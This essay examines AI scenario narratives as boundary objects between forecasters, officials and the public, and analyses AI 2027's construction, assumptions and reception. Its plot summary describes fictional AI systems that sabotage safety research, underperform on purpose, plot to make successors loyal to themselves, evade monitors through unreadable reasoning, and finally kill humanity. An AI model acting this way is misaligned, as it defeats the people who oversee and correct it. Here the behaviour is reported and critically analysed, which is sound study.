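# AI scenario narratives between forecasters and policymakers

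## Boundary objects, scenarios and wargames

A scenario narrative is a dated, causally connected story of how the future might go, meant to be taken as a whole. Military planners, oil companies and climate researchers have used such stories for decades. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) now write them too. The best known of these is AI 2027, published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Several organisations also run tabletop exercises on the same material. In these facilitated games, people play governments, companies or other actors and decide what each does as a scenario unfolds. People in security usually call them "wargames".

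Suppose a forecaster, a security official and a voter all read one such story, in which an AI company automates much of its own research, a foreign state steals the resulting system, and a government has a few weeks to respond. The forecaster looks at the dates and wants to know what growth rates the author assumed, how wide the uncertainty is, and which claims someone could check in two years. The security official cares less about whether the theft comes in one year or four than about whether it could happen at all, which office would hear of it first, and what that office could do. The voter, who has neither the forecaster's models nor the official's clearance, wants to know whether to worry and what to ask candidates.

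They also differ in what they can check. The forecaster can redo an extrapolation but has no special insight into how a cabinet behaves in a crisis, and the reverse is true of the official. The voter mostly has to rely on the authors' reputation and on whether the story is coherent. Still, all three can talk about "the theft" and know roughly what the others mean. Sociologists of science call something that links people in this way a "boundary object", though the term has stricter requirements than one might expect.

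### The zoology museum at Berkeley

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of biology James Griesemer developed the idea of boundary objects in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989) to explain how the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, worked between 1907 and 1939. They started from the observation that scientific work needs cooperation among people who disagree with each other, and that the work still gets done.

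Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908. She paid for the building, salaries, equipment and expeditions, and she wanted a record of Californian wildlife before farms and towns displaced it. Joseph Grinnell, the director she chose, wanted this too, but he also had a theory to develop. He thought that environmental change drives natural selection, and to work this out he needed specimens from the same places over decades, each with notes on where and when the collector had found it. Amateur collectors wanted to contribute to real scholarship and to get some scientific backing for conservation. University administrators cared about money and prestige. Backwoods trappers, who supplied animals that were hard to catch, mostly wanted cash. In a 1911 letter, Alexander complained that it was next to impossible to persuade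 a trapper not to club his catch on the head, which broke the skulls.

These people never settled what the museum was for, and Alexander showed little concern for the content of Grinnell's theory. They agreed on a narrower aim, which was to preserve intact, well-labeled samples of California's animals and plants. Trappers and administrators did not need to share that aim, because money was enough to recruit them.

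Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success partly to Grinnell's strict methods. He told collectors to record the altitude and county of every capture, to keep a single series of numbers for each expedition, and to write full notes even when the information seemed worthless, since nobody could foresee what later researchers would need. The rules specified how to collect but not why, so an amateur could follow them without knowing any evolutionary theory or agreeing with Grinnell's.

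Method alone did not hold the groups together, so the paper introduces boundary objects. These are artifacts that several communities use for their own purposes but that keep enough common identity to link the communities' work. They are loosely structured when groups use them in common and tightly structured when a single group uses them.

They found four types at the museum and warned that the list was incomplete. Repositories are indexed collections, such as a library or the museum itself. People can take what they need from them without first agreeing on a purpose. An ideal type is a description abstract enough to use in many places but not exact for any of them. Their example is the species, a concept that matches no individual specimen but that both collectors and theorists could use. Coincident boundaries are objects that share an outline but have different contents. The collectors'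 maps of California showed trails, campsites and good places to collect, while the biologists' maps used the same state outline but showed shaded "life zones", an ecological category. Standardized forms, such as the sheet a collector filled in for each animal, gather the same kind of information from scattered sites.

Of Star and Griesemer's types of boundary object, a scenario narrative comes closest to the ideal type, since nobody expects the future to match it in every detail. A long technical appendix can serve as a repository. The narrative is an awkward fit, though, because an ideal type works by being fairly vague, and a scenario gives specific months and names institutions. Its readers probably share only a rough version of the text, such as an outline of the plot and one or two dates.

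Star and Griesemer also contrast their account with an earlier model by the sociologists Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law, in which a scientist recruits allies by recasting their concerns in his own terms, until they all have to go through him to get what they want. At Berkeley, several people were doing this to each other at the same time. Grinnell chose research problems that suited the region Alexander wanted to document, and her collecting in turn supported his theory. When authors publish an AI scenario and officials simply adopt the authors' concerns, the older model describes the case well. Star and Griesemer admit that their history leans towards the director and the patron, whose papers are in a central archive, and says less about the collectors and trappers, so it is less certain how free the latter were to shape the museum.

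### Star's clarification and three tests

Other disciplines quickly took up the concept, mostly as interpretive flexibility, the capacity of the same thing to mean different things to different groups. In *This is Not a Boundary Object*, Star (2010) wrote that the original article had three components: interpretive flexibility, the structure that an object takes on from the information and work needs of the groups around it, and the movement between ill-structured and more tailored uses. She complained that much of the later literature had concentrated on flexibility and often confused it with that movement.

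If flexibility were the only criterion, almost anything would qualify as a boundary object, as the blog Reading Sociology (2011) notes in its summary of Star's argument. Star's own example was the American flag, which people read in conflicting ways. Stoytcheva's *The American flag in context* reports that Star thought it more interesting to study the networks of people whose work intersects through the flag than to label it a boundary object because of those readings. Trompette and Vinck's *Regreso sobre la noción de objeto frontera* describes the same loose use of the label across the literature. Some authors apply it to any artifact that sits between two groups, and then seem to feel excused from analysing how the groups coordinate. In Trompette and Vinck's view, this neglects the infrastructure of conventions and standards that an object brings with it.

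If a forecaster, an official and a voter read one AI scenario in three ways, that shows only that the scenario has interpretive flexibility. Star's argument can be turned into three further tests, though she did not list them herself: use, core and traffic.

An object passes the use test if each group does some of its own work with it. Changing a model, a contingency plan or a budget because of a scenario counts as use, but reading the scenario or praising it in a speech does not. Opinion surveys are weak evidence of use. *Participatory scenarios as a tool to link science and policy* (Chaudhury, Vervoort and colleagues, 2013) describes a programme in which scientists, officials and others wrote scenarios for East African food systems over three workshops. A questionnaire then asked participants, in effect, whether the process had been credible, relevant to decisions and fair. These questions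 are sensible, but a participant can answer yes to all of them and then work exactly as before. The researchers said they would continue to track whether practices changed.

Tillement's *Between heterogeneity and cooperation* gives an example closer to government. It reports on three focus groups about scenarios for France's nuclear reactors, with people from politics, engineering and industry, and universities. Some scenarios helped these communities work together without prior agreement. Others pushed a single message or were too opaque to base a decision on, and these hardened the divisions between the communities. Politicians in particular seemed remote from the scenarios, and their decisions did not appear to follow from them. Three focus groups in one country are thin evidence, but they concern scenarios and the people who are supposed to act on them, and they suggest that the use test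 is hardest to pass in politics.

The core test checks whether the groups are dealing with the same thing. On the Californian maps, the shared core was the state line. In a scenario, it would be the main sequence of events and the assumptions whose failure would change the outcome. If officials remember that spies will steal AI systems, forecasters remember that AI research will speed up, and neither group needs the part the other remembers, the scenario gives them little in common beyond its title.

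Agreement on a core can also last for a while and then break down. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* describes the "Bali Box", a set of figures published in 2007 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The figures showed how far developed countries as a group would have to cut emissions to keep warming below 2 °C, and a fairly broad range of actors at the Bali climate talks united around them. Then the scientists who had produced the numbers published an analysis that also quantified cuts for developing countries. Critics attacked the figures as unfair, and the box lost its authority. The early agreement had depended on people not looking hard at a judgement about who owes what, and this may also be the case when other documents full of numbers win support from several sides at once.

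An object passes the traffic test if groups move between the loose version they share and the precise versions they use in their own work, and if work on one side changes work on the other. Climate sensitivity, the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, is Lahn's clearest case. Modellers first used it to compare their models with each other. Assessment reports then adopted it as a shorthand for how bad things might get, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and the IPCC's chair presented that estimate to governments in Berlin in 1995. Policymakers' interest changed the science in turn, by giving researchers a reason to pin the quantity down as a real property of the climate rather than a yardstick for models. Traffic can also start with policymakers. Governments that wanted to regulate several greenhouse gases together needed a common unit, and scientists supplied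 one, the "global warming potential". The scientists offered versions for three time horizons as candidates for discussion, but policymakers treated the metric as settled fact and used it to calculate emission allowances and price carbon credits.

For an AI scenario, movement between the loose and precise versions would mean that an official's objection, such as that no ministry moves that fast, changes the next version of the story or the forecaster's model. Without such changes, the scenario may reach many readers, but its writers have no collaborators. Star also warns, in a passage that Moore reproduces, that administrators and regulators tend over time to control this movement and make the two versions equivalent. A ministry would do something similar if it copied a year from the story into its planning documents as a fixed assumption.

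All three tests may be too strict for a young field. *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts* (2007) points out that typical boundary objects, such as forms and maps, have a standardized structure. This leaves open how groups begin to work together before they have such structures, which is arguably the position of AI forecasters and security officials. A scenario that fails the traffic test in its first year could still lead to something that later passes.

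### Trading zones

Peter Galison, a historian of physics, proposed a related idea, the trading zone, in his 1997 book *Image and Logic*. He used it to explain how theorists, experimenters and instrument builders cooperate even when they disagree about what their shared terms mean. He compared them to peoples who trade without a common culture. Such peoples agree on the rules of exchange and, where they meet, develop a pidgin, a simplified contact language that may in time grow into a full language. A trading zone is a setting where groups with different theories and vocabularies exchange work through a limited shared language of this kind. The idea overlaps with that of boundary objects, and Star and Griesemer themselves call Grinnell's collecting rules a "lingua franca" and describe trade between the museum's groups. But a boundary object is an artifact that people can use miles apart without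 learning to speak to each other, as the collectors and the theorists largely did, whereas a trading zone requires them to meet repeatedly and learn some shared words. A published story therefore cannot be a trading zone on its own, though a series of tabletop exercises with the same forecasters and officials in the room conceivably could be.

### Scenarios, forecasts and tabletop exercises

A forecast is a claim about the future with a probability or range attached, so it can later be scored. One common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If an event does not occur, a forecast of 20% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 90% scores 0.81. A scenario narrative has no such score as a whole. Critics can grade individual claims in it, but it also contains causes, motives and turning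 points, which are the reason many people read it.

Chaudhury and colleagues distinguish scenarios from forecasts in the way scenario planners usually do. They define scenarios as portrayals of alternative futures that their makers consider plausible, without the claim to certainty they associate with forecasts. This contrast is a little unfair, since good forecasts don't claim certainty either. Because the definition refers to multiple futures, a single story, however careful, is only part of the method.

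The modern practice goes back to Herman Kahn, a physicist turned strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In the 1950s there was no record of nuclear wars from which to calculate probabilities, so Kahn wrote out hypothetical sequences of events to see how such a war might begin, where leaders would face a decision and what would follow from each choice. He borrowed the word "scenario" from film. In the same decade, his RAND colleagues Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier ran political games in which specialists played governments and referees ruled on whether a move was plausible. The two techniques have been closely related ever since. In a scenario narrative the author has already chosen what happens next, while in a tabletop exercise the players choose, within whatever limits the designers have set.

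Pierre Wack brought scenarios into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s his team gave managers stories in which oil-producing states held back supply and the price jumped, and something very similar happened in the autumn of 1973. In two 1985 articles for the *Harvard Business Review*, Wack counted a scenario as a success when it changed what managers took for granted about their business, though people often retell the episode as a successful prediction. Shell's first scenarios had only laid out the uncertainties, and managers could do nothing with them. The later ones challenged managers' assumptions. Wack's standard is close to the use test and has little to do with whether the dates were right.

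Scenario planners still disagree about what scenarios are for. Chaudhury and colleagues borrow a distinction between problem-oriented work, which tries to reduce uncertainty and values scientific accuracy, and actor-oriented work, which treats writing scenarios as a way for participants to learn. They connect the second kind with Kahn's phrase about thinking the unthinkable. A detailed AI story with a quantitative model behind it can be read as both kinds. A forecaster will tend to judge it by its accuracy, while an official may be content if he learns of a problem he had not considered, so they can reach opposite verdicts even when they agree on the facts.

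### Modal and median years

Dates cause the most confusion between these readers, and part of the trouble is arithmetic. An author has to put each event in some year. One natural choice is the modal year, the single most likely one. Another is the median year, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. When the probabilities are lopsided, with a peak early on and a long tail of later possibilities, the two can lie years apart. Take an invented forecast for some AI milestone, in which no single year after 2035 has more than a 4% chance:

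| Year | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 8% |
| 2031 | 16% | 24% |
| 2032 | 11% | 35% |
| 2033 | 7% | 42% |
| 2034 | 5% | 47% |
| 2035 | 4% | 51% |
| Later, or never | 49% | |

The modal year is 2031, which has the highest probability of any single year. The median year is 2035, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. An author who sets the milestone in 2031 has chosen the most likely year and can consistently believe there is a 76% chance that the milestone won't be reached by the end of that year.

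A forecaster will ask for the whole table of probabilities. An official who hears only "2031" may plan as though that were the expected date, and a voter who sees 2031 pass uneventfully may decide that the author was wrong, even though the author gave that outcome a 75% chance. These odds also partly protect authors from criticism, because a story set in the modal year is hard to refute when the year passes. Readers can hold the author to account only if the probabilities were public beforehand.

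## How AI 2027 was built and what it assumes

AI 2027 is named for the year its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered most likely for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development. When the team started work in the summer of 2024, 2027 was also close to Kokotajlo's median, his co-author Eli Lifland recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. The blogger Scott Alexander, another co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean a roughly one in five chance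 that events move at least that quickly.

But that same week Kokotajlo told a New York Times columnist that he and his colleagues predicted AI systems better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". The column also ran as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). The website of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes the story as its authors' best guess. In November 2025 they added a note there that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat longer.

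### Authors, drafts and reviewers

Five people signed the document. Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024. In 2021 he wrote a similar forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like". He predicted American controls on chip exports to China, but in 2024 rather than 2022, and he also expected a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Lifland ranks first on the leaderboard of a forecasting tournament run by RAND. Thomas Larsen founded an AI safety advocacy group in Washington, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, specialises in forecasting chip production. Alexander joined as a volunteer in October 2024. The biographies they published list no posts in government, the army or intelligence services, although much of the plot is set in such institutions.

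Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues drafted *AI 2027* in chronological order. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and began again. In the preface to the printed edition (2025), they write that they did this many times, whereas the website mentions only one restart. Working forwards keeps each period consistent with the one before, but an early mistake carries through to everything after it.

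This procedure produced the darker "race" ending. The authors then wrote a "slowdown" ending from roughly the same starting point, to show a more hopeful outcome. In a note on the website, the AI Futures Project says this was harder because the team was trying to reach a good result from a difficult position. Although the two endings look like equal alternatives on the page, the team wrote the first by asking what would happen next and the second by asking what would have to happen for people to stay in control.

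AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, whose players included AI company researchers and congressional staff, and on comments from over 100 people, among them dozens of experts in AI governance and in technical work. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists many of these reviewers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the economist Anton Korinek and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about large language models. The choice of reviewers shows that the team sought out disagreement, but the reviewers did not necessarily accept the forecast. A separate company, FutureSearch, supplied forecasts of timelines, the later speed of progress and revenue. The team also offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

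Alexander's main job was to make all this readable. According to the columnist whose piece The Star reprinted, the group spent nearly a year refining hundreds of predictions before bringing him in. The group jokes on its website that he wrote the fun parts and they wrote the boring ones, and Alexander disclaims credit for the forecast. So how well a passage reads has little to do with how confident the forecasters were in it. Lifland told AXRP that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen. He accepted that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but thought it worth working through specific hypotheses even when a particular one was unlikely.

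### The plot

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for the leading AI firm, with its rivals three to nine months behind. In late 2025 it is building the largest datacentres in the world and focusing on AI systems that can do AI research. By early 2026 its system Agent-1 lets it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it otherwise would. China is short of advanced chips, so in mid-2026 its government starts to merge the country's AI research around one company, DeepCent. Chinese intelligence agencies prepare to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system.

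OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to American officials in February 2027, and Chinese spies steal it soon after. The President orders retaliatory cyberattacks, which do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. In March OpenBrain completes Agent-3, a "superhuman coder" that does any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. A cut-down version goes on sale in July. Investors love it, but 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain. By August the White House sees AI development as an arms race. It has contingency plans to give OpenBrain rival companies' datacentres and asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack China's datacentres.

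Agent-4 arrives in September and is better than any human at AI research. Its training has rewarded success at difficult tasks much more than honesty, which the trainers can check only in narrow areas. It ends up misaligned, with goals its developers did not intend. It sabotages research that might expose this and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The older Agent-3, which helps to monitor it, then finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do that work badly. The evidence remains circumstantial. In October an insider leaks a memo about the evidence to the New York Times, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company managers. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

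In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins officials' trust by ordinary means, mainly by giving very good advice. The AI Futures Project stresses that the plot would still work if Agent-5 lobbied no better than a typical corporate lobbyist. By the end of 2028, new industrial zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, but its real purpose is to carry out a bargain between the two misaligned systems. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone.

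The slowdown ending begins with a 6–4 vote the other way, so the two endings differ by the votes of two committee members. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers and questions isolated copies until their stories contradict each other. It then shuts Agent-4 down and trains a weaker system that reasons in plain English, so that researchers can see when it is plotting. To protect the American lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to move rivals' computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain has an aligned system by January 2028 and superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans in every domain, by April. China's system is still misaligned and secretly betrays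 its own government for a share of the resources in space. War is averted and most people become rich, but a small committee controls the AI.

The AI 2027 team says it endorses neither ending as a plan. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Larsen used to work, praises the document but considers only the race ending realistic and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other. The team had promised separate policy recommendations and published them in July 2026. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more transparent and spreading power more widely. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says that this plan, unlike AI 2027, is not a prediction.

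### Story, boxes, footnotes and supplements

AI 2027 keeps its story brief and puts the supporting detail in expandable boxes, footnotes and research supplements. The theft of Agent-2, for example, takes only a few sentences. A monitoring system detects an unusual transfer early one morning, and the company's leaders tell the White House. On the website, readers can open a box that explains how the spies did it. An insider with administrator access helps them into about 25 servers, they copy around 4% of the model from each, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. A footnote explains that OpenBrain cannot simply close every fast connection afterwards, because datacentres that train a model together have to exchange its weights quickly. A research supplement on security supports this account. Four others cover timelines, "takeoff" (how fast AI improves once it can automate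 coding), computing power and the goals AI systems might acquire.

A voter can read only the story, or turn to the authors' short summary or video. For an official, the boxes and footnotes are probably more useful, because they name offices and legal instruments. According to one footnote, the people who know about Agent-2 are 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 government staff, of whom 15 are from the White House and 10 from the Department of Defense. Forecasters will want the supplements and the footnotes with claims they can score. AI 2027 predicted, for instance, that agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software.

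The authors also put much of their doubt in the footnotes. When Agent-4's scheming "gets caught" in the story, they add in a note that they find it very plausible that nobody would catch it. When the Department of Defense hires OpenBrain through a particular kind of contract, they explain in another note that they are not at all confident in this choice and picked something specific to be concrete. The printed edition puts footnotes on the same page as the text and moves the boxes into 23 appendices. On the website, the boxes stay closed until the reader clicks on them.

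The boxes and supplements in AI 2027 are what Star and Griesemer call a repository, a collection from which people take what they need for their own purposes. So two people can both say they have read AI 2027 when the plot is the only part they both read.

### The progress multiplier

The AI R&D progress multiplier connects the story to the supplements. It measures how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. AI 2027 gives the example of OpenBrain making as much progress in one week with AI as it would have made in 1.5 weeks without, which is a multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run, so it can stay low while the workforce becomes enormous. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times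 human speed. The multiplier is still only 4, because experiments need scarce computing power and each extra coder adds less than the last.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

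AI 2027 estimates that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing power for the other half. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, multiplying the pace of algorithmic progress by *m* speeds up overall progress by a factor of about (*m* + 1)/2. AI 2027 doesn't state this formula, but it roughly fits the scenario's estimate that the tenfold multiplier of June 2027 makes overall progress about five times faster.

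They also warn that the multiplier compares two speeds and does not imply unlimited improvement. If the cost of training a model as capable as GPT-4 had been halving every year and the multiplier suddenly jumped to 100, the cost would then halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, AI researchers working 100 times faster would reach the same limits after 18 to 37 days. The cost would halve perhaps five to ten times in all and then level off.

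The multiplier therefore determines how soon researchers reach a ceiling, but the height of that ceiling needs a separate estimate. AI 2027 accounts for this in September 2027, when OpenBrain is making a year's algorithmic progress every week and is about to reach the limit of Agent-4's design. Progress continues because a new design, Agent-5, raises the limit. In the AI Futures Project's summary chart, the multiplier reaches 2,000 at superintelligence. A reader who thinks new designs are hard to find, however many researchers look for them, can accept every figure in the table and still reject the events that follow.

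AI 2027 dates the milestones after the superhuman coder by estimating how long humans alone would need to get from each one to the next, then dividing that time by the average speedup from AI. With invented numbers, a step that would take humans five years takes five months if AI makes the work 12 times faster on average. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August, a "superintelligent" AI researcher in November and general superintelligence in December. Both the human-only time and the speedup are judgements. Nobody can observe the human-only time directly, because no leading company will go without AI long enough to provide a comparison.

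### How uncertainty grows after 2026

AI 2027 mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores through the end of 2026. It warns that events become much harder to predict from 2027, when AI starts to speed up its own development and progress departs from those trends. In the scenario, AI systems go from being able to do most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks during that year. AI 2027 describes this pace as roughly a median guess, but says the change could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster.

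Under that range, a change that takes twelve months in the story could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. The pace affects the politics at least as much as the technology. At the slow end, there would be time for another presidential election, new laws and perhaps a treaty, and a two-month lead would matter much less. At the fast end, the leaked memo, the subpoenas and the foreign summits of October 2027 would come too late to affect anything. The scene in which a committee weighs the evidence and votes could happen only at a pace somewhere in the middle.

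AI 2027 gives a second warning just before its endings, because the rest of the story relies on guesses about the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans. The authors compare this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They start their tabletop exercises in April 2027 for a related reason. They consider it the last point in the story that comes close to a robust prediction.

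### Eight load-bearing assumptions

A load-bearing assumption is a premise whose failure would change the outcome. For example, the plot depends on China obtaining the model somehow. It does not depend on the method of the theft, which differs between the two editions while the rest of the plot stays the same. In the printed edition, the spies take an encrypted file and use a stolen key, while on the website they extract keys through a side channel, an unintended leak of information from the hardware. The table lists eight load-bearing assumptions.

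| Assumption | Where the authors argue for it | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can soon automate the coding side of AI research | Timelines supplement; box on the superhuman coder | Researchers who measure AI capabilities; statisticians |
| Automation then speeds up progress many times over | Takeoff supplement; boxes on the multiplier and later milestones | Economists of innovation; machine-learning researchers |
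| Training produces goals that developers did not intend | AI goals supplement; box on alignment over time | Alignment researchers |
| Developers cannot prove this in time | Boxes on AI reasoning and on the alignment plan | Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of AI systems |
| China steals a leading model and stays a few months behind | Security and compute supplements; box on the theft | Cybersecurity and intelligence specialists; chip analysts |
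| One American company is clearly ahead | The story itself | Industry analysts |
| The US government backs that company and does not stop it | The story, footnotes and exercises | Political scientists; former officials |
| Superintelligence quickly gains factories, robots and weapons | Box on the robot economy | Manufacturing engineers; economic historians |

The case for automated coding starts from measurements by METR, which tests how long a task AI systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled human would need. According to the figures AI 2027 cites, this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the trend keeps accelerating, AI could do software tasks that take people years, with 80% reliability, by March 2027. Critics have disputed the model built on this trend, and it has been revised, first to later dates and then, as the AI Futures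 Project reported in 2026, because coding had progressed faster than expected. The exact year matters less than it seems to, because the story could end the same way if the same events began in 2031, with China still close behind and oversight still weak.

The scenario depends more on the second assumption. The New York Times columnist expected powerful AI soon, but doubted that a superhuman coder would automatically acquire the other skills that research requires, and thought progress would probably meet serious bottlenecks. In the story, the missing skill is "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, and OpenBrain trains it into its systems within months. If that training took ten years, governments would face a series of ordinary policy problems rather than a crisis in a single autumn.

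AI 2027 concedes that the literature contains no consensus on misaligned goals, and it offers one specific hypothesis to be concrete. Whether anyone in the story could prove that the AI's goals are misaligned depends heavily on a technical guess. In March 2027, OpenBrain's systems switch from reasoning in written English to "neuralese", long lists of numbers that people cannot read. AI 2027 acknowledges that if AI systems still reason mostly in honest English when they start to automate research, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic". The slowdown ending also depends on whether people can read the AI's reasoning, because OpenBrain makes it readable again and finds a way to align its systems in about three months. Someone who thinks alignment will take decades has reason to side with MIRI about that ending, whatever the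 committee in the story decides.

AI 2027 assumes that a single company leads. A later scenario from the same group departs from this premise. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from the observation that several companies were competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026, and it gives OpenBrain two rivals only one month behind. In that scenario, a government has no obvious single company to side with, and an AI system trying to take control has to contend with systems built by other firms.

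For the physical takeover, AI 2027 infers that a robot economy run by superintelligences could double in about a year or less, though it admits that this is hard to predict. It bases the estimate on the conversion of American factories to war production in the 1940s and on the fact that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. A much slower build-up would leave people in control of power stations and weapons for longer. This matters in the race ending, where Consensus-1 kills people only once robots can replace them.

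The political assumptions in AI 2027 have the least support. None of its five supplements covers how governments behave. Only three of the eight takeaways in its summary, those on automated research, misaligned goals and model theft, refer readers to a supplement for the reasoning. The takeaways on racing, the choice between war and a deal, and the concentration of power do not. Ali Farhadi, who was then running the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the New York Times columnist that the forecast did not seem grounded in scientific evidence. That criticism is too sweeping for the coding trend, which others can measure, but it is fairer to the chapters set in the White House. In a single line of a footnote, AI 2027 says that Congress and the courts could not stop OpenBrain because both are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. A former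 congressional aide could probably comment on that claim in detail, but there is no model behind it to correct.

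## What officials, forecasters and the public took from AI 2027

In May 2025, about seven weeks after AI 2027 came out, US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. He was at the US embassy in Rome, talking to Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast. Vance did not name the paper but told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," and added that he had not listened to the episode. Douthat replied that anyone who had read the paper had the gist, and moved on to his last question. People who follow AI policy have since drawn opposite conclusions from the next few sentences of the conversation.

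### Vance on a pause and on China

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reprinted much of the transcript with his own comments in *AI #117*. Just before Vance mentioned the paper, he worried that people might soon wake up in a world with no cybersecurity, where nobody could count on a safe bank account and AI-driven trouble in space had crippled communications. He spent longer on the worry that teenagers might come to prefer chatbots to dating. He was relaxed about the economy, where he expected relatively slow change and thought truck drivers would get more sleep and higher wages. Vance did not take this view of the pace of change from AI 2027, in which AI systems overtake humans at every task within about a year.

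Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If America paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" Americans, he said, might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He also said that the American government was not equipped to provide moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped Pope Leo would.

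In an online debate later that year, one critic of the scenario cited this answer as proof of how officials had received it. The critic argued that people read AI 2027 as a cautionary tale about competition with China, whatever its authors intended, and that if it was supposed to make the White House take a pause seriously, it had failed completely. The critic blamed the thriller plot, in which the arms race overshadows the argument about safety. In the story, an American system may turn out aligned but a Chinese one never does, so worrying about safety becomes the same as worrying about America losing. The critic added that anyone who wanted to make policymakers resist regulation would offer them this same choice between pausing and losing to China.

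Another participant found this uncharitable, arguing that officials in Washington had treated new technologies as a contest with China for over a decade and would by default dismiss a question about pausing. Vance instead raised a reasonable question about whether China would stop too, which the participant called a big accomplishment for a single piece of writing. Mowshowitz was also pleasantly surprised. He took the answer as an opening position from someone who might accept a pause if it was necessary and China joined in, provided that America asked.

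The wording of the exchange contradicts parts of both readings. Douthat brought up the pause, so Vance deserves credit only for not rejecting it. The arms race was already Vance's theme, because Douthat referred back to "the reasons you've described" when he mentioned it. Vance is very unlikely to have learned to see AI as a contest from the scenario, since he told a summit in Paris in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 appeared, that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

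Vance's fear also differs from what AI 2027 describes. Americans don't live under AI controlled by the Chinese government in either ending, because China loses control of its own system in both. Vance talked about the race but left out the part where neither government controls what it has built. This gives the critic's complaint some support, although nobody knows whether a duller text would have conveyed more.

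The only known result of Vance's reading AI 2027 is a remark in an interview. He has since sounded more worried about AI, but for reasons with no visible connection to the scenario. In 2026 he held a conference call with the heads of the largest technology companies. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* attributes the call to Mythos, a model built by the AI company Anthropic, which had found and exploited security flaws on its own. That September he told a Christian podcaster that there was "weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasts this tone with the administration's push for deregulation.

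### The House hearing of June 2025

On 25 June 2025, a month after the interview, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. No member or witness mentions AI 2027 or any of its authors in the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), although the hearing would be a likely place for the scenario to come up if it had spread through Congress.

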